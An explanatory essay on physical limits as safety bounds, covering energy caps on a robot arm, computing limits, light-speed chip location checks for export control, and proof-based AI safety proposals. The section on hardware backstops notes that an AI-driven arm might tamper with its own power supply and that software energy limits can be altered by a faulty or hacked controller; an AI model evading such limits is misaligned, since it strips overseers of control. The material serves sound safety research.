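The proof uses only the statistical law, so it holds regardless of who is right about single runs. It also requires no knowledge of how the device works. The same steps apply to energy if the device and the particle don't interact before or after the measurement. In that case, no exact and repeatable device could distinguish $|1\rangle+|3\rangle$ from $|1\rangle-|3\rangle$ for the electron in the trap.

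A device can still come close if its own share of the conserved quantity is uncertain enough, just as a good preparer needs a wide spread of energies. According to *Mathematical foundations of quantum information* (2012), Yanase found that the probability of an error in a spin measurement is about

$$P_e\approx\frac{\hbar^2}{16\,\langle L^2\rangle}$$

where $\langle L^2\rangle$ is the average square of the device's angular momentum. If the device has a typical angular momentum of $10\hbar$, it errs about once in 1,600 measurements. At $1{,}000\hbar$, which is still tiny for any visible object, it errs about once in 16 million.

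The theorem therefore limits the accuracy of a device of limited size, but *Uncertainty principle for quantum instruments and computing* stresses that it doesn't make any quantity unmeasurable. The limit also depends on the measurement being repeatable, and Wigner already saw that a small device can measure spin perfectly without this condition. *'Measurement of Quantum Mechanical Operators' Revisited* (2010) points out that the difficulty can then return when somebody reads the pointer, because the conservation law also restricts that measurement. To avoid this, the pointer's reading must be compatible with the conserved quantity.

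## A machine with a fixed energy supply

The limit on measuring devices is an example of a physical bound, an upper or lower limit that follows from a general physical principle without a detailed model of the system. Energy conservation gives such a bound for any machine, even if nobody knows its design or can read its program. Over any period, the energy that a machine delivers to its surroundings can't exceed what it had in store plus what came in:

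$$E_{\text{out}} \le E_{\text{stored}} + E_{\text{in}}$$

This is the continuity equation with no source, applied to a surface around the machine. The inequality is as reliable as the conservation law, but someone has to supply the two numbers on its right-hand side.

### A robot arm with 10 joules

Suppose a robot arm receives 10 joules for each movement. Raising a mass $m$ by a height $h$ takes an energy of $mgh$, so with a load of 2 kilograms

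$$h \le \frac{10}{2\times 9.8} \approx 0.51\ \text{metres}$$

No program can improve on half a metre, and a real arm does worse because it also has to lift its own weight and its motors lose energy as heat.

The arm could do many other things with the same 10 joules. Pressing a computer key takes about half a newton over four millimetres, or 0.002 joules, so the arm has enough energy for 5,000 keystrokes. The energy limit does not determine how hard the arm can push, since 10 joules can supply 20 newtons over half a metre or 10,000 newtons over a millimetre. The arm could throw a 10-gram pebble at 45 metres per second. Without air resistance, it could throw a 100-gram ball 20 metres, far beyond the arm's own length.

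### The inventory problem

The half-metre limit fails if the arm has another store of energy, such as a compressed spring, a counterweight or a cylinder of compressed air. The arm also stores energy when it is raised. A five-kilogram section that sinks by one metre releases 49 joules, nearly five times the supply. The arm might also save energy from earlier movements, or get some from sunlight or a person pushing it.

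The air around the arm also contains energy. Cooling one cubic metre of it by one degree would release about 1,200 joules. As with the tank of water that might start circulating by itself, only the second law of thermodynamics rules out using this heat to lift the load, and it does so only if everything nearby is at the same temperature.

The limit from $E=mc^2$ can be calculated without listing the machine's energy stores, but it is far too high to be useful here. A useful limit requires such a list, and the case of radium showed that the list can be incomplete.

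Safety engineers know this problem well. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a standard from OSHA, the US federal workplace safety agency, sets rules for people who repair machines. Its definition of an energy source lists electrical, mechanical, hydraulic, pneumatic, chemical and thermal energy, then adds "or other energy". After disconnecting the supply, workers must also release or restrain any stored energy, verify that the machine is de-energized, and continue checking if energy could build up again.

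### Small inputs and large releases

A machine can also release energy that it never contained. In 1983 the physicist Lorne Whitehead described a row of 13 dominoes, each 1.5 times as tall as the one before. According to Futility Closet's *The Bigger They Are* (2022), he used a piece of cotton to tip the first, which was less than a centimetre high, and this took 0.024 millionths of a joule. The fall of the last released 51 joules, about two billion times as much. In a later version, described in Physics World's *How many dominoes will topple a cathedral tower*, the last domino was a 45-kilogram block.

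Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Domino Magnification*, calls the difference in potential energy between an upright and a fallen domino the "fuel". Whoever stood the dominoes up supplied that energy. A domino 1.5 times as large in every dimension has 3.4 times the mass and a centre of mass 1.5 times as high, so it stores about five times the energy. Each fall therefore releases enough energy to tip the next domino.

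Energy is conserved throughout, but capping the energy of the first push doesn't limit the energy released afterwards. A spark of less than a thousandth of a joule can ignite petrol vapour, and a litre of petrol releases more than 30 million joules. Counting only the arm's energy would leave this out, because the petrol is part of the surroundings.

### A computer with one megawatt

Energy conservation alone doesn't determine how much a computer can calculate, because it doesn't relate energy to information. Landauer proposed such a relation in 1961 in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*.

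He pictured a bit as a particle in one of two wells, the left for 0 and the right for 1. To reset the bit, a computer has to bring the particle to the right well using the same sequence of pushes wherever it started. Without friction, this is impossible, because the laws of motion also work backwards, and the reversed process would have to take a particle from rest in the right well to two different places under the same forces. The machine therefore has to give off heat to reset a bit.

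Vaccaro and Barnett (2010), in *Information erasure without an energy cost*, show how to calculate the amount. Keep the bit in contact with surroundings at temperature $T$, and slowly raise the energy $E$ of the unwanted state. Raising it takes work only if the bit is in that state, which becomes less and less likely. The total work is

$$W = \int_0^\infty \frac{e^{-E/kT}}{1+e^{-E/kT}}\,dE = kT\ln 2$$

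where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At the end, the bit is certain to be in the wanted state. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the work is $2.87\times10^{-21}$ joules, which is Landauer's limit for erasing one unknown bit. A computer supplied with one megawatt, or a million joules per second, can therefore erase at most

$$\frac{10^6}{2.87\times10^{-21}} \approx 3.5\times10^{26}\ \text{bits per second}$$

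once it has used up any stored energy.

Cooling the chips doesn't help if the heat ends up in a warm room. An erasure at 3 kelvin gives off a hundredth of the heat it would at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move each joule of that heat to surroundings at 300 kelvin, so the total energy used is the same. If the surroundings were also at 3 kelvin, the limit on the number of erasures would be 100 times higher.

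*Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure* (2026) cites experiments that have tested Landauer's principle since 2012, on systems including magnetic memory bits and a single atom. But Vaccaro and Barnett's main result is that erasing information doesn't always require energy. In principle, a computer could erase bits by using up a supply of aligned spins, which would take angular momentum instead of energy. They acknowledge that such a computer would be very hard to build. Landauer's energy limit assumes that the computer can get rid of its disorder only as heat.

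Present chips are far from the limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient CMOS, the standard chip technology, could become. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors reliably, charge the wires between them and make up for leaking current. Their best estimate of the maximum is $4.7\times10^{15}$ four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times what processors achieved in 2023. One megawatt could therefore power about $2\times10^{19}$ of these operations per second in 2023. If efficiency has kept doubling every 2.7 years, as Ho and colleagues report for graphics processors, the figure is now about $5\times10^{19}$. Each operation then uses as much energy as seven million erasures at Landauer's limit.

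The gap exists partly because one operation switches many transistors and partly because of how chips store bits. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports measurements on memory cells in which the experimenters could count single electrons. The cells did not reach Landauer's limit even when erasure took effectively unlimited time, because they couldn't start in thermal equilibrium.

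On a fixed energy supply, Landauer's limit allows too much computation to give much reassurance about what a computer can do. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that a language model uses about $10^{19}$ times the minimum energy for each token (a word or part of a word). This is roughly 0.3 joules per token, or three million tokens per second from one megawatt. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), so a megawatt would power 50,000 brains. Since brains already run on this little power, no correct physical bound can rule out a one-megawatt machine that thinks as much as 50,000 people.

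### Computing without erasing

A computer can avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing anything. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, three pairs of inputs are possible, so the gate has lost information. A gate that also outputs its inputs loses no information and can run backwards.

Landauer considered logically reversible machines but thought they wouldn't be useful, because their memory would fill up with intermediate results, and clearing it for the next program would dissipate as much energy as the erasures they had avoided. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, described a method that avoids this problem. The computer records every step, copies the answer onto blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, so that each step removes its own record and only the input and the answer remain. The method needs extra time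 and memory, but there is no minimum energy that each operation must dissipate.

Engineers have built partial versions. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) counts about a dozen programmes that have made test chips whose circuits return most of their switching energy to the power supply. *RENESIS* (2026) notes that such circuits trade speed for energy roughly one for one. Their energy losses are also still far above Landauer's limit. In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) proposes using the spins of single electrons instead, and calculates that a gate could then use less than $kT\ln2$.

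So a one-megawatt power limit caps the number of operations only if the computer erases bits. The ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated also depends on this condition, since they explicitly exclude reversible designs.

### Limits on speed and memory

The Margolus-Levitin theorem does apply to reversible computers. It gives the shortest time in which a quantum system can change into a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the original. Suppose the system has probability $|c_n|^2$ of having energy $E_n$, measured from its lowest possible energy. The overlap between its states at the start and at time $t$ is

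$$S(t) = \sum_n |c_n|^2\, e^{-iE_nt/\hbar}$$

and the two states are fully distinguishable when $S=0$. The proof in *Spacetime foam* (2008) uses the fact that $\cos x \ge 1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}(x+\sin x)$ for every $x\ge0$. Put $x=E_nt/\hbar$ and average over the energies. When $S=0$, the averages of the sine and the cosine are both zero, which leaves

$$0 \ge 1-\frac{4Et}{h}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t \ge \frac{h}{4E}$$

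where $E$ is the average energy and $h$ is Planck's constant. One joule therefore allows at most $6\times10^{33}$ changes per second.

$E$ is the energy the computer contains, not the power it receives. A reversible computer could in principle store one second's worth of its supply, a million joules, and reuse it repeatedly. To bound its speed, we would again need to account for all the energy it stores.

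| Limit | Rate for one megawatt | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chips of 2026, extrapolated from Ho and colleagues | $5\times10^{19}$ four-bit operations per second | Efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years |
| Best possible CMOS, according to Ho and colleagues | $4.7\times10^{21}$ four-bit operations per second | The chips aren't reversible |
| Landauer | $3.5\times10^{26}$ erasures per second | The waste heat ends up at 300 kelvin |
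| Margolus-Levitin | $6\times10^{39}$ changes of state per second | The computer contains one million joules |

Energy alone doesn't limit the speed of a computer, although many physicists have treated the Margolus-Levitin rate as such a limit. Jordan (2017) showed this in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* by designing a quantum system that carries out any number of logical steps while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states. He argues that a real limit also needs assumptions about how densely information can be packed and how fast signals can travel.

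The Bekenstein bound, which Jacob Bekenstein derived from the physics of black holes, limits the density. A region of radius $R$ that contains a total energy $E$, including the energy of its mass, can hold at most

$$I = \frac{2\pi RE}{\hbar c\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

For a one-kilogram computer with a radius of 10 centimetres, this is about $2.6\times10^{42}$ bits, far more than any real memory.

The history of these limits is a reason for caution. In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, Landauer (1994) wrote that most of the initially plausible conjectures in the field had turned out to be wrong, including some of his own.

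### Limits that somebody has to build

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) proposes limiting AI systems with physical mechanisms that would restrict a machine's speed, force and reach "independent of its software state". He compares them to a circuit breaker, which responds to the current, not to persuasion or deception. He sees them as a way to back up software safeguards, not replace them.

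Young supports this with two results about software. He proves that checking whether a statement correctly describes its own meaning is NP-complete even in a simplified version, so no known method solves every case quickly. He also argues that no written specification can fully capture an ambiguous concept such as harm. The first result is about the hardest cases, so typical ones may still be easy. But the case for a backstop doesn't depend on either result, because software can also fail through ordinary bugs or attacks. Young's proposal is still a research agenda, and he doesn't calculate a bound for any particular machine.

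The 10 joules show what such a design would involve. A circuit breaker isn't enough, because a 10-amp breaker on a 230-volt supply lets through 10 joules every four thousandths of a second. An engineer could instead power the arm from a capacitor, with a mechanical switch that never connects it to the mains and the motors at the same time. A capacitor of 2,000 microfarads at 100 volts stores

$$\tfrac12 CV^2 = \tfrac12\times0.002\times100^2 = 10\ \text{joules}$$

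Physics then guarantees that the arm can't draw more than this from its supply during a movement, whatever its program does. It doesn't guarantee that the switch works, that nobody fits a larger capacitor, or that the voltage stays at 100; at 200 volts, the capacitor would store 40 joules. An arm that can press buttons may also be able to tamper with its own power supply. Limits on speed, force and reach would need separate mechanisms, since the 10-joule limit doesn't restrict any of them by itself.

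Many energy limits in robotics are less secure because they exist only in software. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) describe the energy tank, a running record in the control program of how much energy the controller may still use. The tank is meant to make the robot passive, meaning that it can't give out more energy than it has stored or received. According to *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (2022), only passive control guarantees stable contact with every passive environment, even an unknown one. But a faulty or hacked program could alter the record. OSHA similarly counts devices that physically block energy, such as a manual disconnect switch, as isolating a machine, but not push buttons.

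### From energy to harm

Zanella and colleagues warn against confusing passivity with safety, because a passive robot can still release its stored energy in a sudden burst. They also show how much the effect of a given energy depends on the circumstances. Suppose a robot with an effective mass $m_R$ and speed $v$ hits a part of the body with mass $m_H$ that is free to move. The energy that compresses the tissue is

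$$\Delta K = \tfrac12\,\frac{m_Rm_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2$$

A robot with an effective mass of 3 kilograms moving at 1 metre per second has 1.5 joules of kinetic energy. If it hits a body part with a mass of 1 kilogram, 0.375 joules go into the tissue. If the body part is trapped against a wall, all 1.5 joules can go into the tissue.

For one common robot arm, the safe speed on contact with a hand averages 2.2 metres per second if the hand can move away. If the controller doesn't know which part of the body the arm might hit, or whether that part is trapped, the limit falls to 0.10 metres per second. At that speed, the arm has only about 0.03 joules of kinetic energy, less than 1/300 of the 10 joules in the example. These limits are cautious because they come largely from tests of when pressure becomes painful.

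Other dangers hardly depend on the robot's energy. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report on Google DeepMind's AI models for robots, says such robots need "semantic action safety" as well as limits on contact force, because they work in places nobody has mapped out for them. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) lists limits on payload and workspace alongside rules against touching plugged-in devices or anything with a biohazard label. A capacitor can limit the robot's energy, but it can't enforce rules that depend on recognising an object or its label.

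The gap is wider still for a computer, because its output is information and somebody else usually supplies the energy for what happens next. In his 1873 *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*, Maxwell listed small causes with large effects, including the spark that kindles a forest and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". He thought more complex beings have more of these points of instability.

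A limit on a machine's energy limits the harm it can do only if the harm requires energy and the machine can't release any from elsewhere. The inventory has to include every energy store within reach, such as gas pipes, loaded shelves, and people who might act on a message. An inspector could check that inventory in an afternoon for an arm bolted to the floor of an empty room, and 10 joules would then limit the damage, but nobody could complete the inventory for a computer connected to the internet.

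## Chip location by signal delay: what the speed of light can prove

A device that answers an unpredictable question within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,499 kilometres away, whatever it is made of and whoever controls it, because no signal can travel faster than light. Unlike an energy limit, this limit can be used without an inventory of the device's surroundings. Governments and chip companies now want to use response delays to check whether AI chips have been smuggled abroad.

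### Why no signal outruns light

Suppose a signal travels a distance $\Delta x$ in a time $\Delta t$, at speed $u$. For an observer moving in the same direction at speed $v$, special relativity gives the time between departure and arrival as

$$\Delta t' = \gamma\left(\Delta t - \frac{v\,\Delta x}{c^2}\right) = \gamma\,\Delta t\left(1-\frac{uv}{c^2}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

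If $u$ is no greater than $c$, the bracket is positive for every observer slower than light, so they all agree that the signal left before it arrived. If $u$ is greater than $c$, some of these observers find that the signal arrived before it left.

Two such signals could produce a contradiction. If messages could travel at four times the speed of light, an astronomer could send one to a pilot whose ship is moving away at 80 percent of the speed of light. It reaches the ship 15 seconds later, at a distance of 60 light-seconds. The pilot replies at once with a signal that travels at four times the speed of light relative to the ship. By the astronomer's clock, the reply arrives 41 seconds before the pilot sends it, which is 26 seconds before the astronomer sends the original message. The astronomer could then read the reply and decide not to send the message it answers.

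This argument assumes that such loops are impossible and that the laws, including those for the new signal, are the same for every steadily moving observer. A signal that travelled faster than light only relative to one special state of motion would create no loop, but it would break Lorentz symmetry. Much of the evidence for the speed limit is therefore evidence for that symmetry.

### The neutrinos of 2011

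In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos from CERN had covered the 730 kilometres to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would have. Light needs 2.4 milliseconds for that distance, so the neutrinos seemed to exceed the speed of light by 25 parts in a million. The measured difference was six standard deviations from zero.

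There were good reasons to doubt OPERA's result. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light-years away arrived within hours of its light. With the excess speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived four years early. OPERA's neutrinos had far more energy, however, and the excess might grow with energy. But Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos as fast as OPERA's would lose much of their energy on the way by producing electrons and positrons, and the detectors recorded no such loss.

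Early in 2012 the OPERA team found a loose fibre-optic connection between a GPS receiver and the experiment's main clock. It delayed the timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos look early. A second fault, in the clock itself, had hidden about 15 nanoseconds of the error. Once both faults were corrected, the neutrinos' speed agreed with the speed of light, and other experiments in the same laboratory got the same result. The quoted significance had covered only the errors the team knew about.

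Later tests are far more sensitive. In 2017 gravitational waves and gamma rays from two merging neutron stars reached Earth 1.7 seconds apart after travelling for about 130 million years. Their speeds therefore differ by at most a few parts in $10^{15}$, unless the gamma rays left much later than physicists assume. In 2024 the LHAASO observatory in China used a gamma-ray burst from 2022 to test whether light's speed depends on its energy. Any change proportional to energy is less than one part in $10^{17}$ for photons of a trillion electronvolts.

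A signal that exceeded the speed of light by one part in $10^{15}$ would move the 1,499-kilometre bound by about 1.5 nanometres. Only a new kind of signal that badly violated Lorentz symmetry could change the bound enough to matter, and physicists have no evidence of one.

### Entanglement carries no message

Measurements on two entangled particles can give matching results at any distance, which may look like a signal faster than light. But nobody can use them to send one. Suppose one experimenter chooses a measurement $x$ and gets result $a$, and a distant colleague chooses $y$ and gets $b$. Quantum mechanics gives the probability of each pair of results as

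$$p(a,b\,|\,x,y) = \langle\psi|\,A^x_a\otimes B^y_b\,|\psi\rangle$$

where $\psi$ is the shared state and the operators $A$ and $B$ represent the results at the two places. The colleague doesn't see $a$, so we add up all its possible values. For any measurement, the operators $A^x_a$ sum to the identity, which leaves

$$p(b\,|\,x,y) = \langle\psi|\,1\otimes B^y_b\,|\psi\rangle$$

The choice $x$ no longer appears, so the colleague sees the same proportions of results whatever the first experimenter does. They have to compare notes to discover that their results match, and the notes travel no faster than light.

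### Isolation by distance

Light takes slightly more than a millisecond to travel 300 kilometres. If two sites are that far apart, nothing that happens at one can affect the other within the next millisecond. This is a stronger guarantee of isolation than a wall or a disconnected cable can give. The two sites can still coordinate if somebody gave them a common plan beforehand.

Relativistic cryptography builds on this. One of its tasks is bit commitment, in which a bidder fixes a yes or no without revealing it and can't change it later. In 1997 Dominic Mayers, and independently Hoi-Kwong Lo and Hoi Fung Chau, proved that quantum communication alone can't make this secure against a cheat with unlimited computing power. Adrian Kent showed in 1999 that the light-speed limit on signals can help make it secure.

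A simple version uses two agents of the bidder, 300 kilometres apart, who share a secret random number $a$. At the first site, the auctioneer hands over a random number $r$, and the bidder's agent immediately returns

$$y = a + b\,r \pmod p$$

where $b$ is 0 for no and 1 for yes, and $p$ is a large prime number. Since $a$ is random, $y$ reveals nothing about $b$. Less than a millisecond later, the second agent announces $b$ and $a$ to the auctioneer's representative at the other site, and the auctioneer checks that the numbers fit. To keep both answers open, the second agent would need to know both $y$ and $y-r$, and therefore $r$, which can't have arrived yet. If $p$ is around $10^{30}$, guessing $r$ is hopeless.

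Further rounds can extend the commitment. In 2016 Ephanielle Verbanis and colleagues in Geneva sustained a commitment for 24 hours between sites 7 kilometres apart, which required them to complete each round within about 23 millionths of a second.

The speed of light can isolate two computers on Earth from each other for only about 42 milliseconds at a time, because they can be at most about 12,740 kilometres apart, measured straight through the planet. Isolating them for a full second would require putting them 300,000 kilometres apart, most of the way to the Moon.

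### The distance bound

Suppose someone sends a device a random number and receives a correct reply, one that depends on the number, after a time $t$. The question had to reach the device and the answer had to come back, so light could have covered twice the distance $d$ in that time:

$$2d \le ct, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

A 10-millisecond round trip puts the device within 1,499 kilometres of the questioner in a straight line. The number sent to the device has to be unpredictable, because otherwise the device could send its answer early. The calculation relies on the questioner's clock but not the device's.

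Internet traffic travels mostly through glass fibre, where light moves at about 200,000 kilometres per second. At that speed, the same reply could have come from at most 1,000 kilometres away. This tighter limit holds only if the signal went through ordinary fibre. Radio waves in air travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum, so a reply by radio could come from well beyond 1,000 kilometres. The 1,499-kilometre limit is strict because it holds for any route and any equipment, as a provable limit on AI hardware must.

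Real replies take longer than the minimum. If routing, processing or a deliberate pause adds a delay $\delta$, then

$$t = \frac{2d}{c} + \delta, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{ct}{2} = d + \frac{c\,\delta}{2}$$

Each millisecond of added delay makes the device look up to 150 kilometres farther away, and no delay can make it look nearer. A fast reply therefore proves that the device is close, but a slow one could also come from a nearby device.

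### Landmark servers and the chip's key

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but its officials have no reliable way to locate a chip after it is sold. GPS is a poor solution because its signals often can't get through data centre walls and can be forged, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Several proposals use signal delay instead. Computers at known places, called landmarks, send a signal to the chip and time its reply. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald says that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than the delay allows.

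Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. If the landmark receives the chip's reply within 13 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, even if the signal travelled at the vacuum speed of light. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could easily meet that limit, because a signal takes only 5 milliseconds to travel there and back along a 500-kilometre cable.

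Proving a chip's location is much harder in Taiwan. The strait between it and the mainland is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a landmark on Taiwan's coast would have to receive a reply within 0.87 milliseconds to rule out the mainland. Ordinary network equipment can use up much of that time.

Routing can also make the strict bound useless over long distances. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes data that travelled from Moscow to New York through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki. The straight distance is about 7,500 kilometres, but the route was 11,050. At fibre speed, a round trip along it takes 110 milliseconds. The strict bound for that delay is 16,600 kilometres, more than the Earth's diameter, so it would not rule out any place on Earth.

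Based on some trials with real delay data, IAPS predicts that calculations using the speed of light in a vacuum would fail to confirm permitted chips quite often, perhaps in more than half of cases. Its basic formula instead uses the speed of light in fibre, which confirms more chips but no longer proves where they are.

A later, unsigned design with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, sets out how such a system might run:

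1. The operator rents landmark servers, with extra ones near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks time signals to one another, to learn how delay relates to distance on real networks.
3. The chip proves its identity with a secret key and a certificate that the manufacturer stored in its hardware.
4. Each landmark times about 20 exchanges and keeps the shortest.
5. The system combines the distances from several landmarks, and repeats the check over hours or days before anyone acts on a suspicious result.

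Keeping the shortest time is sound because every exchange gives an upper limit on the distance, and the smallest limit is the most informative. The second step is less secure because it fits a curve that holds for only about 95 percent of the measurements. In roughly one case in 20, the true distance exceeds the supposed maximum, so the curve is a generalization about internet traffic that allows exceptions. The design cites research that used 80 landmarks to locate computers in Europe to within about 100 kilometres, which is enough to tell most countries apart but not to settle cases near a border.

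The secret key connects the delay to a particular chip. A landmark sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the landmark checks the signature. Most AI chips can't run this exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays the messages. Signing also takes time, and each millisecond can add as much as 150 kilometres to the uncertainty in the chip's distance. To reduce this uncertainty, Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed in 1993 that the questioner time only a rapid exchange of single random bits, and that the device sign a record of the exchange afterwards. An impostor too far away would have to guess each answer before the question arrived, with a 50 percent chance of being right, so its chance of passing 30 rounds is about one in a billion.

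From the speed of light, we can conclude only that something close enough produced the reply. Whether it was this chip depends on the secrecy of the key and the security of the hardware around it, which are matters of engineering.

### Proving a position without a secret

In 2009 Nishanth Chandran, Vipul Goyal, Ryan Moriarty and Rafail Ostrovsky proved that a device without a secret key can't establish its location by exchanging ordinary messages. In their setting, several verifiers around a position send messages that meet there. A device at that position has to combine them and answer every verifier on time. But cooperating devices elsewhere can copy the messages, share them and give each verifier the right answer at the right moment. This is true even if the cheating devices have limited computing power. Chandran and colleagues did find a method that is secure if they can store only part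 of a very large burst of data.

The theorem is consistent with the distance bound. Each verifier still knows that some device is within $ct/2$, but it may be a different device for each one, so there may be no device where all the circles overlap. A secret key that can't leave the chip solves this problem, because every bound then applies to the same object.

Quantum messages seemed to make the key unnecessary, since nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. But in 2011 Harry Buhrman and colleagues proved that cooperating cheats can defeat any such scheme if they share enough entanglement. Entanglement doesn't let them send signals faster than light, but it does let them coordinate their answers with only one exchange of messages. The general attack needed an enormous amount of entanglement. Salman Beigi and Robert König soon reduced that amount, though it still grows exponentially with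 the size of the quantum messages. Buhrman and colleagues also proved that secure schemes exist if the cheats share no entanglement. The security of quantum position verification therefore depends on an assumption about how much entanglement the cheats share, which doesn't follow from relativity.

Experiments have begun only recently. In 2025 a Dutch team including Kirsten Kanneworff and Wolfgang Löffler used single photons to demonstrate the main steps of a scheme that still works when some photons are lost. In 2026 Gautam Kavuri, Krister Shalm and colleagues reported a test that didn't require trusting the quantum devices. Assuming that any cheats share only limited entanglement, they confined one party to a stretch of a line about two and a half times shorter than classical methods allow. Both are laboratory demonstrations, still far from checking chips in a commercial data centre.

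### Nvidia's software

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company went further on 30 November 2026 and will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia says it will also keep inspecting customers' sites.

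Fleet Intelligence uses signal delay and other data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Light travels that distance and back in about 0.2 milliseconds.

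Experts disagree about how much such checks can achieve. IAPS thought a system could cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It prefers delay checks backed by physical inspections to the other methods it compared, but warns that they have significant shortcomings. It expects them mainly to generate leads for investigators. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, partly because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque installations.

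Nvidia seems to have differed from its trade group on whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

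### The Chip Security Act

Those rules are in the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. The committee version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The department can choose among options that include delay checks and periodic audits at the customer's site, so it could carry out the law without using the speed of light. Rehman objects that audits on a predictable schedule would give smugglers time to prepare.

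Reports differ on how the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, in which nobody counts individual votes. *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office, and the list of official actions in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* both give a count of 42 to 0, and the list records it as a vote by "Yeas and Nays". The recorded count is the better evidence. The committee may also have taken a voice vote earlier that day, which would explain the difference.

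By early December, supporters were trying to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed to add it along with two other chip export bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed.

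Congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but its inclusion in the published text, dated 8 December, remained unconfirmed. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report on the bill by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, describes a cap on chip shipments to China and a ban on licences for the most advanced chips, but doesn't mention location checks. The bill was not yet law.

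## Proposals for AI safety proofs based on physics

A fast reply proves that some device is nearby, but it doesn't show what the device will do next. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro want proofs of what a system will do, even for AI systems far more capable than people. They start from the fact that no amount of intelligence lets an AI prove a false theorem or break a law of physics.

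### Proofs that a machine can check

Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. Metamath, a system for writing mathematical proofs, has a checker of only 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write both a program and a proof that the program is safe. They would run the checker themselves and discard any program whose proof failed.

Tegmark and Omohundro's design has three main parts:

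- Proof-carrying code, an idea that George Necula introduced in 1998, is software that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification.
- Compliant hardware refuses to run code without such a proof.
- A provable contract is a rule inside secure hardware that checks a condition before a machine acts. A drone, for example, wouldn't take off without a proof that the flight was safe.

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, if terrorists tried to use AI to make and spread a deadly virus, the chips in a data centre would not run an uncertified design program, the DNA synthesiser would not fill the order, and the drones would stay on the ground. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the most powerful programs in use to be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and other AI tools would rewrite them as ordinary code. People would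 keep control of the specifications.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing less than proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every world that fits a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a capable AI may find out how. This inference holds if the axioms completely describe the machine and its surroundings. If they don't, a missing proof means only that the property fails in some world that fits the axioms, which may not be ours.

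A safety proof shows that if certain assumptions $A$ are true, then the system is safe:

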